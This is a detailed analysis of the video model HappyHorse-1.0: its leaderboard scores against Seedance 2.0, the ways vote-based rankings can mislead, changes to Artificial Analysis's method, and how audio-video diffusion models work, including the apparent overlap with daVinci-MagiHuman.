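The score fell back to 1357 in June, about 30 points below its level for part of April. The headlines about a lead of more than 100 points appeared when the score was at its peak. Even so, every recorded lead on this board from April to June was at least 60 points.

The vote counts also suggest that testing began before the model first appeared on the leaderboard on 7 April. HappyHorse gained about 1,400 votes a day on this board between 8 and 10 April. At that rate, its first 5,062 votes would have taken more than three days, so testing would have started on about 4 or 5 April. Artificial Analysis may have shown the new model more often at first, in which case testing would have started later. By December, it listed a model only after a minimum number of votes, and a similar rule in April would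 explain the delay.

### Clips with sound

HappyHorse entered both audio boards in second place. In text-to-video, it started 14 points behind Seedance 2.0 but took the lead within days, by 10 April if the press release that Barchart carried is accurate. It was 12 points ahead by mid-April, but in June the two models were tied at 1,211 points.

Artificial Analysis listed Seedance 2.0 first in June, but gave both models a range of first to second place because the votes did not show which was better. The margins were ±9 for Seedance 2.0 and ±10 for HappyHorse, so the margin on the gap was about 13 points. HappyHorse's true win rate against Seedance 2.0 could have been from 48% to 52%. The earlier leads of 14 and 12 points were not firm either, since they were about as large as that margin, and the margins in April were probably wider because there were fewer votes.

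For image-to-video with sound, Seedance 2.0 led in every snapshot that gives both models' scores, by 1, 2 and then 14 points. Atlas Cloud wrote that HappyHorse had topped all four boards since appearing in early April, but also called the results with sound "effectively a draw". With a gap of one or two points, first place could change between recalculations.

HappyHorse took two first places for silent video. Anyone who cited them to call it the best AI video model left out that the clips had no sound, which mattered most to buyers who wanted speech or music.

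In June, the same page showed HappyHorse with an 84-point lead without sound and a tie with sound. The simplest explanation is that viewers preferred HappyHorse's pictures and Seedance 2.0's sound, and the two preferences roughly cancelled out. If the sound were about equal, as Atlas Cloud thought, the clips would be harder to tell apart, but HappyHorse would still keep some of its visual advantage. However, the boards may also have used different prompts, and a prompt that asks for dialogue tests different skills from one that asks for a landscape.

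Both models were far ahead of the others on that board. Kling 3.0 Omni was third with 1,099, so HappyHorse and Seedance 2.0 should each have beaten it in about 66% of votes. Google's Veo 3.1 had 1,094 and the best version of Sora 2 had 1,080. Based on the votes, a buyer who needed sound that spring had no reason to prefer one of the two leaders over the other.

### Results in other rankings

Arena, formerly LMArena, is the best independent check because it collects blind votes differently. People write their own prompts there, and since March 2026 only the person who wrote a prompt has voted on the resulting clips, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Those voters know what they wanted, but they ask for whatever interests them, so the mix of prompts is less balanced than a set that a testing firm designs.

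The calculation is much the same. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* presents the leaderboard software, which fits a Bradley-Terry model and calculates confidence intervals. LMArena published the code, so outsiders can check the method.

HappyHorse came second on Arena. Around late April, it had 1,444 points for both text-to-video and image-to-video, while Seedance 2.0 had 1,460 and 1,454. Those gaps of 16 and 10 points mean Seedance 2.0 should win about 52% and 51% of votes against HappyHorse. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported these scores and noted that Arena still labelled both models' results preliminary.

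Arena's near-tie agrees quite well with Artificial Analysis's audio boards, though it appears to contradict the silent ones. Arena ranks clips with sound and silent clips together. Its image-to-video leaderboard, for example, lists Google's Veo 3 once with audio and once without. If voters there heard HappyHorse and Seedance 2.0 with sound, the gap should be small, as it is on the audio boards.

On 6 March, before HappyHorse entered, the leading text-to-video model on Arena (2026) was one of Google's, with 1381 ±16. HappyHorse later scored about 60 points higher. Scores from different dates are only roughly comparable, but HappyHorse and Seedance 2.0 ranked above the older models on two leaderboards with different voters and prompts. The leaderboards differed mainly in which of the two ranked higher.

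HappyHorse's score on Arena then stayed almost the same while other models overtook it. On 1 December it was thirteenth of 51 models for image-to-video on Arena (2026), with 1,443 points. Seedance 2.0 was seventh with 1,479. The gap between them had grown from 10 points to 36, which is equivalent to Seedance 2.0 winning about 55% of votes between the two. The early scores were preliminary, and the later ones suggest that they slightly overstated how well HappyHorse did against its closest rival. On 14 April, Arena also added HappyHorse to a separate leaderboard for editing existing videos, a week before it added Seedance 2.0.

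*RoboJudge* (2026), an October study of video generation for robotics, ranked "HappyHorse" first among 17 models but does not specify whether this was version 1.0 or the later 1.1. An AI judge, rather than human voters, scored each model on how physically plausible its clips were and how well they followed instructions. The overall score is the average of the two.

HappyHorse scored 4.067 overall. Alibaba's Wan2.6 Flash came second with 3.927, and Veo 3.1 Lite and a version of Kling tied for fifth with 3.680. HappyHorse came first because of its score for following instructions, 4.313, which was well ahead of Wan2.6 Flash's 4.027. It came third for physics with 3.821, just behind Wan2.6 Flash and further behind LingBot Video, which was poor at following instructions.

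This is mild support for HappyHorse's quality from a test independent of the Video Arena. It can't help settle which model ranks first, because Seedance 2.0 was not among the 17 models. The AI judge also seems to rate videos differently from human viewers. In the June ranking for text-to-video with sound, voters put Wan 2.6 well below Veo 3.1 Lite, but *RoboJudge* placed the Flash version of Wan 2.6 above it.

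## What can make a vote-based ranking misleading

A narrow confidence interval rules out only errors due to chance in the votes. A ranking can still mislead if a developer chose its entry from many private attempts, if people voted dishonestly, if the prompts or clips favoured one model, or if customers get a different model from the one voters saw. Most research on these problems is about text chatbots, and there is little direct evidence that any of them affected HappyHorse-1.0. Artificial Analysis has since changed its method in ways that reduce most of these problems.

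### Choosing the best of many private versions

Near the end of development, a company usually has several versions of a model that differ slightly in their training. It could enter them all in a ranking under code names and publish only the best score. That score will tend to be too high, because the top version owes its place partly to luck in the votes it received.

Suppose a company enters two identical copies of a model that deserves a score of 1300, and luck is equally likely to put each copy 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A single copy would score 1300 on average. With two copies, the higher score is 1310 in three cases out of four, and 1290 only when both are unlucky. The higher score therefore averages 1305, even though both copies deserve 1300. With ten copies, at least one would almost certainly score 1310.

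Voting errors follow a bell curve, so large errors are rare. If a company tested ten identical models with 1,000 votes each, the top one would score about 17 points too high on average. If the company then launched that model and it received 4,000 more votes, the average error would shrink to about 3 points, because the new votes played no part in choosing the model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that this was happening on Chatbot Arena, the text ranking run by LMArena (now called Arena). They combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 random matchups from the site between January and March 2025 to look for models with code names. Meta had 27 private versions there shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for models that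 can interpret pictures. Google had ten, the start-up Reka had one, and academic labs had none.

The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose chatbots compete on the same leaderboard. Its simulated estimates of the benefit are also inconsistent. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

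The team also ran a real test by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of this. LMArena objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that this width determined the result. In its own simulation, based on real votes, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it disappeared as new votes came in. LMArena also pointed out that the two identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the 17-point gap between them was ordinary noise.

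LMArena is right about how much luck can raise a score. With 3,000 votes per model, ordinary statistics suggest that the best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure and far below 100. LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* explains that this bias grows slowly with the number of copies, so entering 50 is not much more useful than entering 20.

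But a company that tests different versions can also find the one that voters like best, and that advantage doesn't fade. LMArena considers this harmless because helping companies identify their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is true only if voters prefer models for qualities that make them better. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that chatbot answers with bulleted lists, or of a particular length, tend to do better. He wanted a footnote beside any first-place model giving the number of versions its maker had tested and the scores of the ones it didn't release.

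LMArena planned more limited changes. It would state explicitly that every company may test several versions, and it would mark a model's score as provisional if the maker had tested more than ten in parallel. The label would stay until the model received 2,000 new votes after its release. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that private testing gives no advantage from luck if the ranking uses only votes cast after release.

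They found that openly submitting duplicates can still help, since each copy is another chance at a lucky score. In their simulations of Arena's leaderboards, one extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. These models had many close rivals, so a few points could move them several places. They proposed that makers rank their own models in advance. If a copy then scored higher than the one its maker had ranked above it, the leaderboard would lower its score to match.

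There is no public evidence that Alibaba tested several versions of HappyHorse in the Video Arena. Even if it did, luck would explain little of the lead for silent clips. HappyHorse's margin of error on 8 April was ±11 points, according to *Happy Horse 1.0*. With that margin, the luckiest of 50 identical copies would have scored about 13 points too high, far less than HappyHorse's 82-point lead. For clips with sound, HappyHorse was always within 14 points of Seedance 2.0 in the recorded scores, so a little luck could have decided which model came first.

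University of Michigan Engineering reported that a new model can also look stronger than it is when some models have had many more comparisons than others. The imbalance was modest on Artificial Analysis's board for text-to-video with sound. By June, HappyHorse had 6,857 votes there, and all but one of the other models had between about 4,300 and 8,200.

### Coordinated voting

Hiding the models' names protects a ranking only if voters can't guess them. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that it was often possible to tell which chatbot had written a reply. They then used records of 1.7 million real votes from Chatbot Arena to simulate a group of people who always voted for the same model. Roughly a thousand dishonest votes were enough to change the ranking. The researchers ran everything offline, so the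 real leaderboard was unaffected. Its operators told them that they knew of no actual attempt at such manipulation.

The researchers recommended that voting sites require people to log in, limit how often they can vote, use tests that block bots, and look for voters whose choices differ suspiciously from everyone else's. Chatbot Arena already had some of these defences and was adding others. Someone with enough money could still hire enough real people to get around the defences, but cheating would cost much more.

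Close rankings can change easily even when everyone votes honestly. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), removing a few votes can change the order of the leading chatbots.

Wallstreetcn's *Mysterious "Happy Horse" Dominates Leaderboard, Crushing Seedance 2.0* (2026), published on 8 April, reported that many readers first wondered whether someone had manipulated HappyHorse's score. The article gave no evidence of manipulation, and argued that blind votes are harder to manipulate than ordinary tests, whose questions a model's maker can prepare for.

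A voting campaign could explain the unusually favourable votes of 8 to 10 April, but a change in the audience after the model became famous could explain them equally well.

It would also have taken a lot of fake votes to create the whole lead. If HappyHorse had been only as good as Seedance 2.0, about a quarter of its 5,062 votes on 8 April would have had to be fake, assuming its typical opponent scored around 1200. A campaign on one site also wouldn't explain why HappyHorse came a close second on Arena, which has different voters. Artificial Analysis may already have been counting only its screened evaluators in April, in which case a campaign among the public couldn't have affected HappyHorse's votes.

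### The prompts

Honest voters can produce a misleading ranking if they see an unusual selection of prompts. The Wallstreetcn article repeated an unconfirmed claim, attributed only to "some" people, that portraits and talking people made up more than 60% of the Video Arena's samples and that HappyHorse was naturally good at them.

If it were true, it could matter a lot. Suppose HappyHorse beat Seedance 2.0 in 65% of votes on portraits and 50% of votes on everything else. If portraits made up 60% of the votes, HappyHorse would win 59% overall, a lead of about 63 points. If they made up 20%, it would win 53% and its lead would fall to about 21 points, even though the models and the voters' tastes were the same.

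Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured this effect in more than 100,000 votes from LMArena. Adding the kind of prompts that suited a particular chatbot could raise it by as many as 15 places, even though every added vote reflected a genuine preference. The paper recommends grouping prompts and weighting each group equally. It mentions Artificial Analysis as another ranking of this type, but its experiments used only text from LMArena. The results give a reason to ask about the Video Arena's prompts but don't show that anything was wrong with them.

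### The clips and the sound

Artificial Analysis tested Seedance 2.0 at 720p, so some of HappyHorse's lead could have come from a sharper picture. The test was fair to Seedance, since its customers also got 720p, but the difference makes the ranking a less reliable measure of how well the models create a scene or move a character.

Artificial Analysis listed Kling 3.0 at both 720p and 1080p in June, which gives a rough idea of how much resolution affects scores. On the leaderboard for video with sound, the 1080p version scored 6 points higher than the 720p version for the standard model and 18 points higher for the Omni model. The two versions were also in different price tiers, so even these small gaps may not be entirely due to resolution. Resolution could matter more when there is no sound to judge, but it would have to matter several times more to explain HappyHorse's 84-point lead that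 month on the leaderboard for video without sound.

The length of the clips matters because some mistakes take time to appear. A face that slowly turns into someone else's may look fine after three seconds and obviously wrong after ten. The way a site displays the clips also matters, because shrinking the picture can obscure subtle movement and flaws, according to *Phase-aware video generation for physics-grounded dynamics and interactions* (2026), a paper on making generated motion more realistic. There is no record of HappyHorse gaining from either effect in April.

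Listeners tend to prefer the louder of two similar recordings, so a model with consistently louder clips could win votes without having better sound. This could have helped or hurt HappyHorse in the close contests with sound, but it can't have affected its two first places for silent video. Nobody has published a comparison of the two models' loudness.

### Looks and accuracy

A voter who picks the better of two clips may be judging how beautiful it is, how closely it follows the prompt, or whether the objects in it move realistically. A single vote mixes these together. *FIRM-Video* (2026), a study of automatic scoring for generated video, rated them separately on about 29,000 clips. Scores for visual quality were mostly high, so most current models can make a clip that looks good. The models differ more in following instructions and showing a coherent world, where scores varied widely.

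People judge the same clips differently depending on what they are asked. *Proprio* (2026) tests a method for making generated motion more physically believable by having volunteers compare clips made with and without it. In image-to-video, 67.9% preferred the Proprio clips for physical plausibility, but most had no preference on visual quality. In text-to-video, 66.3% preferred them for plausibility and 55.3% for visual quality. A ranking based only on which clip looked better would have missed much of the improvement.

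Even when viewers are asked to judge a video's physics, their votes record what looks plausible to them, which is only an indirect measure of physical accuracy. A splash of water can be wrong in ways that only an engineer would notice. Such errors matter a great deal if the video is used to train a robot, though they hardly matter in an advertisement.

The evidence on whether voters overrated HappyHorse because its videos look good is mixed. Wallstreetcn reported that sceptics on X thought it was still visibly behind Seedance 2.0 in character detail and smoothness of motion. But HappyHorse came first in the RoboJudge study mainly because the AI judge rated it highly for following instructions, and a model that only makes attractive pictures would not follow instructions well.

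### A tested model that differs from the one on sale

The best-known example is Meta's Llama 4, in April 2025. The version that did well on Chatbot Arena was not the one Meta released to the public, so anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its rank would have got a model that voters hadn't tested. LMArena then changed its policies to support "fair, reproducible evaluations", according to a statement that Willison quoted on his blog.

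HappyHorse faced the same risk. Voters were judging it about three weeks before developers could buy it. In that time Alibaba could have improved the model, lowered its quality to make it cheaper to run, or added filters that block certain requests.

Nobody has published a test comparing clips from early April with clips from the version on sale. The score for silent text-to-video had fallen by June. A weaker commercial version would explain the fall, but so would a change in the prompts, voters or opponents. The fall is therefore too ambiguous to count as evidence of a switch.

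### How Artificial Analysis changed its method

HappyHorse's April scores came from an older version of the Video Arena, which worked quite differently by December 2026. Artificial Analysis introduced the changes in stages, and the dates are only approximate. Version 2.0 of the text-to-video test, which had a new set of prompts, probably came after June. Version 2.1 kept those prompts but changed the list of models and the statistics. The image-to-video board with sound was still at version 1.1 on 26 October, when Artificial Analysis described its version 2.1 as "coming soon", but it was using version 2.1 by December.

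The most important change is that Artificial Analysis now counts only votes from its screened evaluators in every video ranking, including those for silent video. Members of the public can still vote in the Video Arena, but a campaign to recruit their votes would no longer affect the rankings. A company could still try to influence the evaluators, but it would first have to find out who they are.

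In text-to-video, about one matchup in five is a quality check, a pair of clips for which there is already strong agreement about which is better. If an evaluator fails these checks, Artificial Analysis throws out every vote from that session. In a session of 50 matchups, about ten would be checks, and someone clicking at random would get all ten right only about once in a thousand sessions. The checks are better at catching careless evaluators than biased ones, since someone who favours one model could still answer them correctly. The description of the image-to-video test doesn't mention these checks, so they may not apply there.

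The text-to-video prompts now cover ten uses, such as advertising, live-action film and social media, and ten abilities, such as physics, camera control and lip sync. There are 1,000 prompts for clips with sound and 500 for silent ones. For each matchup, the system picks a combination of use and ability, all with equal probability, and then a prompt within it. This is close to what Fleisig and colleagues recommend. The design would be hard to reconcile with a test made up of 60% portraits and talking heads, because human anatomy and dialogue are only two of the ten abilities, though people also appear in other prompts.

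Equal weighting means that animated text and app demonstrations count as much as live-action film, though a film studio may not care about them. Artificial Analysis partly addresses this by publishing separate rankings for each use and ability once there are enough votes. But it does not balance visual styles, and most of the prompts ask for photorealistic video, so a model that is excellent at cartoons gets less credit. The image-to-video test has the same number of prompts, but for silent clips the system simply draws from the whole set at random.

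Artificial Analysis also writes deliberately difficult prompts to separate the best models, and retires those that no longer do so. This makes the ranking more informative about hard requests, but it may exaggerate the differences a customer with simple requests would notice.

Evaluators must now let each clip play for at least eight seconds before voting. Most clips are ten seconds long, so evaluators see nearly all of them. If a model can't generate ten seconds of video, Artificial Analysis uses the longest clip it can make. Both clips play at full size in one player, and the evaluator can switch between them. Clips can be up to 1080p, and Artificial Analysis never upscales lower-resolution ones, so a model that produces sharper video keeps that advantage.

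For clips with sound, Artificial Analysis asks evaluators to wear headphones. It also adjusts every clip towards −18 LUFS (a unit of perceived loudness), so a model can no longer win by being louder. It turns each whole clip up or down by a fixed amount, which leaves the balance between speech, music and effects unchanged.

Evaluators see short hints beside each pair of videos about which aspects the prompt is meant to test. In image-to-video, the starting picture also stays visible, which makes changes to a person's face or clothes easier to notice. These measures should move votes from looks towards accuracy, but evaluators still judge by eye, so a waterfall with impossible physics can win if both videos look convincing.

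The hints also make the evaluators less like ordinary viewers, who see a video on their phones without instructions. Huang and colleagues write that a known group of judges gives the organisers of such tests more control, but its preferences may not match those of the product's users. They cite earlier research in which paid online workers rated text very differently from schoolteachers.

Artificial Analysis also changed how it calculates uncertainty. Because scores are relative, a model's score is less certain when its rivals' scores are uncertain, and the confidence intervals in version 2.1 account for this. The firm also simulates the full leaderboard to find the range of places each model could plausibly hold, which makes ties easy to see. On 26 October, the leading model on the image-to-video board with sound, which still used the older version, had 1140 points and a range of first to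 sixth, so the votes did not show that it was the best.

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that even the new intervals may be slightly too narrow, because the calculation treats every vote as independent. In practice one person casts many votes, and several people may judge the same clip. Suppose 5,000 votes come from 500 evaluators who cast ten each, and one person's votes have a small correlation of 0.05. The variance is then larger by a factor of:

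1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

The margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of that, about 1.2, so a published ±11 should be about ±13. The difference would hardly matter for a lead of 80 points but could matter for a lead of 15.

The new rules also partly address the Llama 4 problem. When a model moves to a new host, meaning the service that generates its clips for the arena, votes on its earlier clips stop counting. A model that moved from its maker's private system to a public one would need new votes for its score. The rule doesn't cover a maker that alters a model without changing the host. Artificial Analysis also turns on automatic prompt rewriting if the maker recommends it, so a customer who leaves it off may get worse results than the evaluators saw.

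The biggest remaining gap is in the rules on private versions. Artificial Analysis accepts models that are not yet public, and its published method sets no limit on how many versions a maker may test first and includes no promise to disclose them. New votes will remove the effect of luck, as LMArena argued, but they won't show whether the model in first place was its maker's only attempt or the best of thirty versions.

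## What is known of how HappyHorse-1.0 works

Alibaba has published instructions for using HappyHorse-1.0, but apparently nothing about how it works. The figures that circulated in April, such as 15 billion parameters and 40 layers, came from unofficial websites. The same figures describe daVinci-MagiHuman, a different model released shortly before, and the websites probably copied them.

### What Alibaba has documented

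According to Alibaba Cloud's *HappyHorse text-to-video API reference* (2026), the main official source, HappyHorse accepts prompts in Chinese or English and makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds at 720p or 1080p. Cloudflare also offers the model, and its page *HappyHorse 1.0 T2V* confirms the clip lengths. Alibaba Cloud promises physically realistic video with smooth motion but gives no information about the network's size, design or training data.

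HappyHorse clearly generates sound, although the reference has no setting for it. Artificial Analysis ranked its clips with sound, and fal advertises that the model produces sound together with the picture. When Alibaba released version 1.1 in June, it listed audio among the abilities it had improved since 1.0, according to Wallstreetcn's *阿里巴巴发布视频生成模型HappyHorse 1.1*. okmiku's *Alibaba HappyHorse-1.0*, a post on an AI video site, says the official launch material also mentioned multi-shot sequences.

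fal also lists seven languages in which characters can speak with matching lip movements: Mandarin, Cantonese, English, Japanese, Korean, German and French. This doesn't conflict with Alibaba's two prompt languages, because a prompt in Chinese can ask for a line in French.

Alibaba does not seem to have published a technical report on HappyHorse-1.0. *DualCast*, a November 2026 paper on generating videos for online shops, cites technical papers for SkyReels V4 and Kling-Omni, but only Alibaba Cloud's API documentation for HappyHorse. The researchers could have missed a report, though that is unlikely seven months after the model appeared.

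### Where the other figures came from

fal published several more figures and warned that nobody had independently verified them. They describe a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current AI models, with 15 billion parameters and 40 layers. The model supposedly makes a 1080p clip in about 38 seconds on a single Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, and a five-second clip at 256p in about two seconds. fal credited "the team's own sites", though Alibaba said it had none.

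*happy horse 1.0 deep dive*, from another unofficial site, acknowledges that there was no official report and that its technical information came from notes compiled by "the community". It also wrongly says that no rival had sound. *Happy Horse*, a page from AI/ML API, a company that sells access to models, repeats the 40 layers as fact and calls the design "Transfusion".

The figures fal gives probably came originally from *Speed by Simplicity* (Chern, Teng and colleagues, 2026), which contains all of them. The paper presents daVinci-MagiHuman, an open model from the video company Sand.ai and SII-GAIR, a research group led by Pengfei Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

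HappyHorse may still work in a broadly similar way, since most leading video models now share the same basic steps.

### From noise to a clip with sound

A video contains too much data for a transformer to process directly. Five seconds of 1080p video at 24 frames per second has about 249 million pixels. A separate network, the encoder, therefore compresses the video into latents, a much smaller grid of numbers with enough information to rebuild the picture.

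*Unified Multi-Task Audio-Video Joint Generation* (Wang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the compression figures for APOLLO, an experimental model from Kuaishou. Its video encoder shrinks the height and width by a factor of 16 and keeps three time slices per second. At those rates, the five-second clip becomes a grid of 120 × 68 × 15, or about 122,000 positions. A second encoder reduces the sound from 44,100 samples per second to 43 positions per second, or about 215 for the clip.

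The model uses these encoders during training and when a user supplies a picture. To make a new clip from text, it starts with same-sized grids of random noise.

Next, the model turns the grids into tokens, the units that a transformer processes. In the simplest case, each position becomes one token. A text encoder converts the prompt into tokens too. Sound adds less than 1% as many tokens as the video, according to *JoVA* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025).

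The model must also match each sound to the right moment in the video. *JavisDiT++* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave each sound token the same time label as the frames it accompanies. This cut the error on DeSync, a measure of how far sound and picture are out of step, from 0.942 to 0.807 and took no extra time. An alternative that added attention between individual frames and their sound reached only 0.850 and made generation 28% slower.

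The denoising itself usually relies on a method called flow matching. In training, the computer takes a clean latent from a real clip, z₀, and mixes it with random noise, ε. The noise level σ runs from 0 for a clean latent to 1 for pure noise:

z_σ = (1 − σ) × z₀ + σ × ε

The network receives the mixture and tries to predict its velocity, which is the difference between the noise and the clean latent:

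u = ε − z₀

The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the average squared error of the network's prediction û:

L = average of (û − u)²

Suppose one number in the clean latent is 2, the noise is −1 and σ is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25, and the correct velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. Subtracting σ times the velocity from the mixture gives back the clean value, since 1.25 − 0.25 × (−3) = 2.

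A model that makes sound as well has a loss for each, and training reduces a weighted sum:

L_total = λ_video × L_video + λ_audio × L_audio

In *DreamX-Creator 1.0*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this method for an open model from AMAP, Alibaba's mapping business. They averaged the video and sound losses separately, each over its own tokens, so the much longer video sequence couldn't outweigh the sound. They gave the two losses equal weight at first, but in the final training on selected clips they cut the sound weight to a fifth of the video weight.

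To generate a clip, the model starts at σ = 1, predicts the velocity, moves a small step towards the clean end and predicts again:

z_new = z_old − (step size) × û

The model generates a clip in small steps because its predictions aren't accurate enough to do it in one. Countless different clips fit a prompt like "a guy does a backflip", and pure noise gives little indication of which one to make. The prediction with the smallest average error is a blend of all of them, so a single step would produce a blur. With small steps, the model can settle the overall layout first and add detail later. Decoders then turn the finished latents into pixels and sound waves.

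Many developers add another round of training, in which the model learns to produce clips that score well with judges. Liu and colleagues collected about 25,000 pairs of clips and trained JavisDiT++ to favour the clip in each pair that automatic judges preferred. The objective measures improved only modestly, but human viewers liked the results noticeably better. This kind of training could win a model many votes in the Video Arena, but Alibaba hasn't disclosed whether it trained HappyHorse this way.

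### Fewer steps and sharper pictures

Each denoising step runs the whole network, so the number of steps largely determines the speed. MiniMax-H3, a model used in *Real-Time Joint Audio–Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (Li, Xiang and Guo, 2026), normally takes 50 steps, and a distilled version takes four. If every step takes the same time, the distilled version denoises 12.5 times faster.

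Distillation uses the slow model as a teacher to train a faster student. The student learns to predict the result of a large jump instead of the direction of the next step. In one common method, distribution matching distillation, the student makes clips, and one network estimates how to make each clip more like the teacher's while another estimates how to make it more like the student's. The difference between the two estimates determines how to adjust the student. The student only has to produce clips similar to the teacher's, not copy its intermediate steps.

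Li and colleagues warn that further training with the ordinary flow-matching loss pulls a distilled model back towards small steps, so four steps may no longer be enough.

daVinci-MagiHuman's distilled version takes eight steps. It also does without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, to make the clip follow the prompt more closely.

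Higher resolution also adds a lot of computation. A 1080p frame has about 18 times as many pixels as a 256p one. In full attention, the network compares every token with every other, so that part of the computation grows more than 300-fold. Developers often avoid this by generating a small video and then enlarging it.

daVinci-MagiHuman always starts at 256p. For higher resolutions, it stretches the latents to a larger grid, adds some fresh noise and removes it in five more steps with a second version of the network. At 1080p, many layers in this second network compare only nearby tokens. On one H100, a five-second clip at 1080p takes 1.6 seconds for the small version, 31.0 seconds for the enlargement and 5.8 seconds for decoding, a total of 38.4 seconds. At 540p, the total is only 8.0 seconds.

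In *TaoMate-HD* (2026), a system for streaming video with sound, starting at low resolution made generation 1.6 times faster than working at full resolution throughout. But enlarging the video can affect how well it matches the sound. In the DreamX-Creator tests, enlarging the video to 2K (about 2,000 pixels across) made it look better but increased the DeSync error from 0.135 to 0.173, even though the soundtrack didn't change. daVinci-MagiHuman's enlargement network still receives the sound, partly to keep the lips in time with the speech.

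### One stream or two

In a transformer, self-attention lets tokens use information from other tokens in the same sequence, while cross-attention lets them use information from another sequence. A two-stream model has one network for the picture and one for the sound, usually linked by cross-attention. A single-stream model puts text, picture and sound into one sequence, so the part of the picture that shows a mouth can directly use information from the word being spoken.

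Both designs are in use. According to Li and colleagues, the software company Lightricks uses two streams in LTX-2, while MiniMax-H3 and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 each process a single sequence.

daVinci-MagiHuman is mostly single-stream. Its first four and last four layers have some separate parameters for text, picture and sound, and the 32 layers in between share their main parameters. Many models receive the noise level as an extra input, but this one has to work it out from the noisy latents. Chern and colleagues argue that the simple structure makes the software easier to optimise, because separate streams create irregular patterns of computation.

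The experiments that directly compare the two designs favour a single sequence, but by very different margins. Wang and colleagues built APOLLO both ways. The single-stream version had a DeSync error of 0.650, against 1.163 for the two-stream version, and a lip-sync score of 6.79, against 3.76. The two-stream version also got about two-thirds of words wrong, against fewer than 3% for the single-stream version. However, its sound network had started from random values and may have needed more training to produce intelligible speech, so the comparison is less decisive than it looks.

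The JoVA experiment is fairer because every version had the same capacity and training data. Joint self-attention scored 6.70 for lip sync, while two versions with cross-attention scored 6.51 and 6.57. A third, with an extra layer in the connection, scored only 1.59, so a two-stream design can also perform much worse.

Changing the loss made a much bigger difference. The mouth fills only about 2.3% of the picture, so an ordinary loss gives it little weight. When Huang and colleagues gave the mouth more weight, JoVA's lip-sync score rose from 1.39 to 6.70. It is therefore hard to predict how good a model's lip sync will be just from knowing that it has one stream.

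Sharing every parameter can also make the output worse. JavisDiT++ mixes picture and sound tokens in its attention layers but then processes them in separate parts of the network. A version with fully shared parameters had a higher DeSync error (0.945, compared with 0.807) and produced worse video.

Zhu and colleagues tested finished models of both kinds. A lower DeSync figure is better, as is a higher lip-sync score.

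| Model | Design | Parameters | DeSync | Lip sync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamX-Creator 1.0 | Two streams | 7 billion | 0.135 | 7.84 |
| LTX-2.3 | Two streams | 22 billion | 0.241 | 7.68 |
| MiniMax-H3, open version | Single sequence | 33 billion | 0.271 | 8.74 |
| daVinci-MagiHuman, 512p | Single stream | 15 billion | 0.401 | 6.90 |
| Ovi | Two streams | 10 billion | 0.473 | 7.31 |

The team tested its own model against the others and called the results preliminary, but neither design consistently did better. The smallest model in the table, which has two streams, has the best timing, while a single-sequence model has the best lip sync.

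The evidence on speed is also mixed. JavisDiT++ took 10 seconds to make a four-second clip at 240p, while the two-stream models UniVerse-1 and JavisDiT took 13 and 30 seconds. But UniVerse-1 is about twice the size of JavisDiT and was still much faster, so the number of streams explains only part of the difference. JavisDiT++ is built on one of Alibaba's open Wan models, which is silent, and adding sound to that model increased the running time by only 1.6%. Sound adds little computation when it shares a network with the picture, because there are few sound tokens.

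### How good daVinci-MagiHuman is

Chern and colleagues compared daVinci-MagiHuman with two other open models, Ovi 1.1 and LTX 2.3. An automatic judge gave it the best scores for visual quality (4.80) and for following the prompt (4.18), slightly ahead of LTX 2.3 (4.76 and 4.12). LTX 2.3 was slightly better at physical consistency. In a separate speech test, daVinci-MagiHuman got 14.6% of words wrong, compared with 19.2% for LTX 2.3 and 40.5% for Ovi.

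Ten people also judged 200 pairs of clips each. They preferred daVinci-MagiHuman to Ovi in 80.0% of comparisons and to LTX 2.3 in 60.9%. They preferred LTX 2.3 in 21.9% of its comparisons and rated the rest as ties. Ovi and LTX 2.3 are both open models, and the paper doesn't test daVinci-MagiHuman against closed ones such as Seedance 2.0 or Kling 3.0.

daVinci-MagiHuman did worse in the DreamX-Creator tests. It scored about 0.60 on an automatic measure of visual quality, the lowest of the models compared, while the others scored between 0.61 and 0.69. Ovi got 10.5% of words wrong, fewer than daVinci-MagiHuman, which reversed the earlier result. The two teams used different prompts and speech-recognition tools, and each was testing its own model against competitors.

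### Is HappyHorse the same model?

The figures attributed to HappyHorse match daVinci-MagiHuman almost exactly:

| Feature | Attributed to HappyHorse | daVinci-MagiHuman |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 15 billion | 15 billion |
| Layers | 40 | 40 |
| Attention | Self-attention only | Self-attention only |
| Spoken languages | Mandarin, Cantonese, English, Japanese, Korean, German, French | The same seven, plus some support for others |
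| Five-second clip at 256p | About 2 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| 1080p clip on one H100 | About 38 seconds | 38.4 seconds for five seconds of video |

Two teams working separately could easily choose a single-stream design, and might even choose the same model size. But they would be very unlikely to get the same running times as well, because those depend on the number of steps, the decoder, the upscaling method and how well the engineers tuned the software. Either the two models are closely related or somebody took the figures from the paper.

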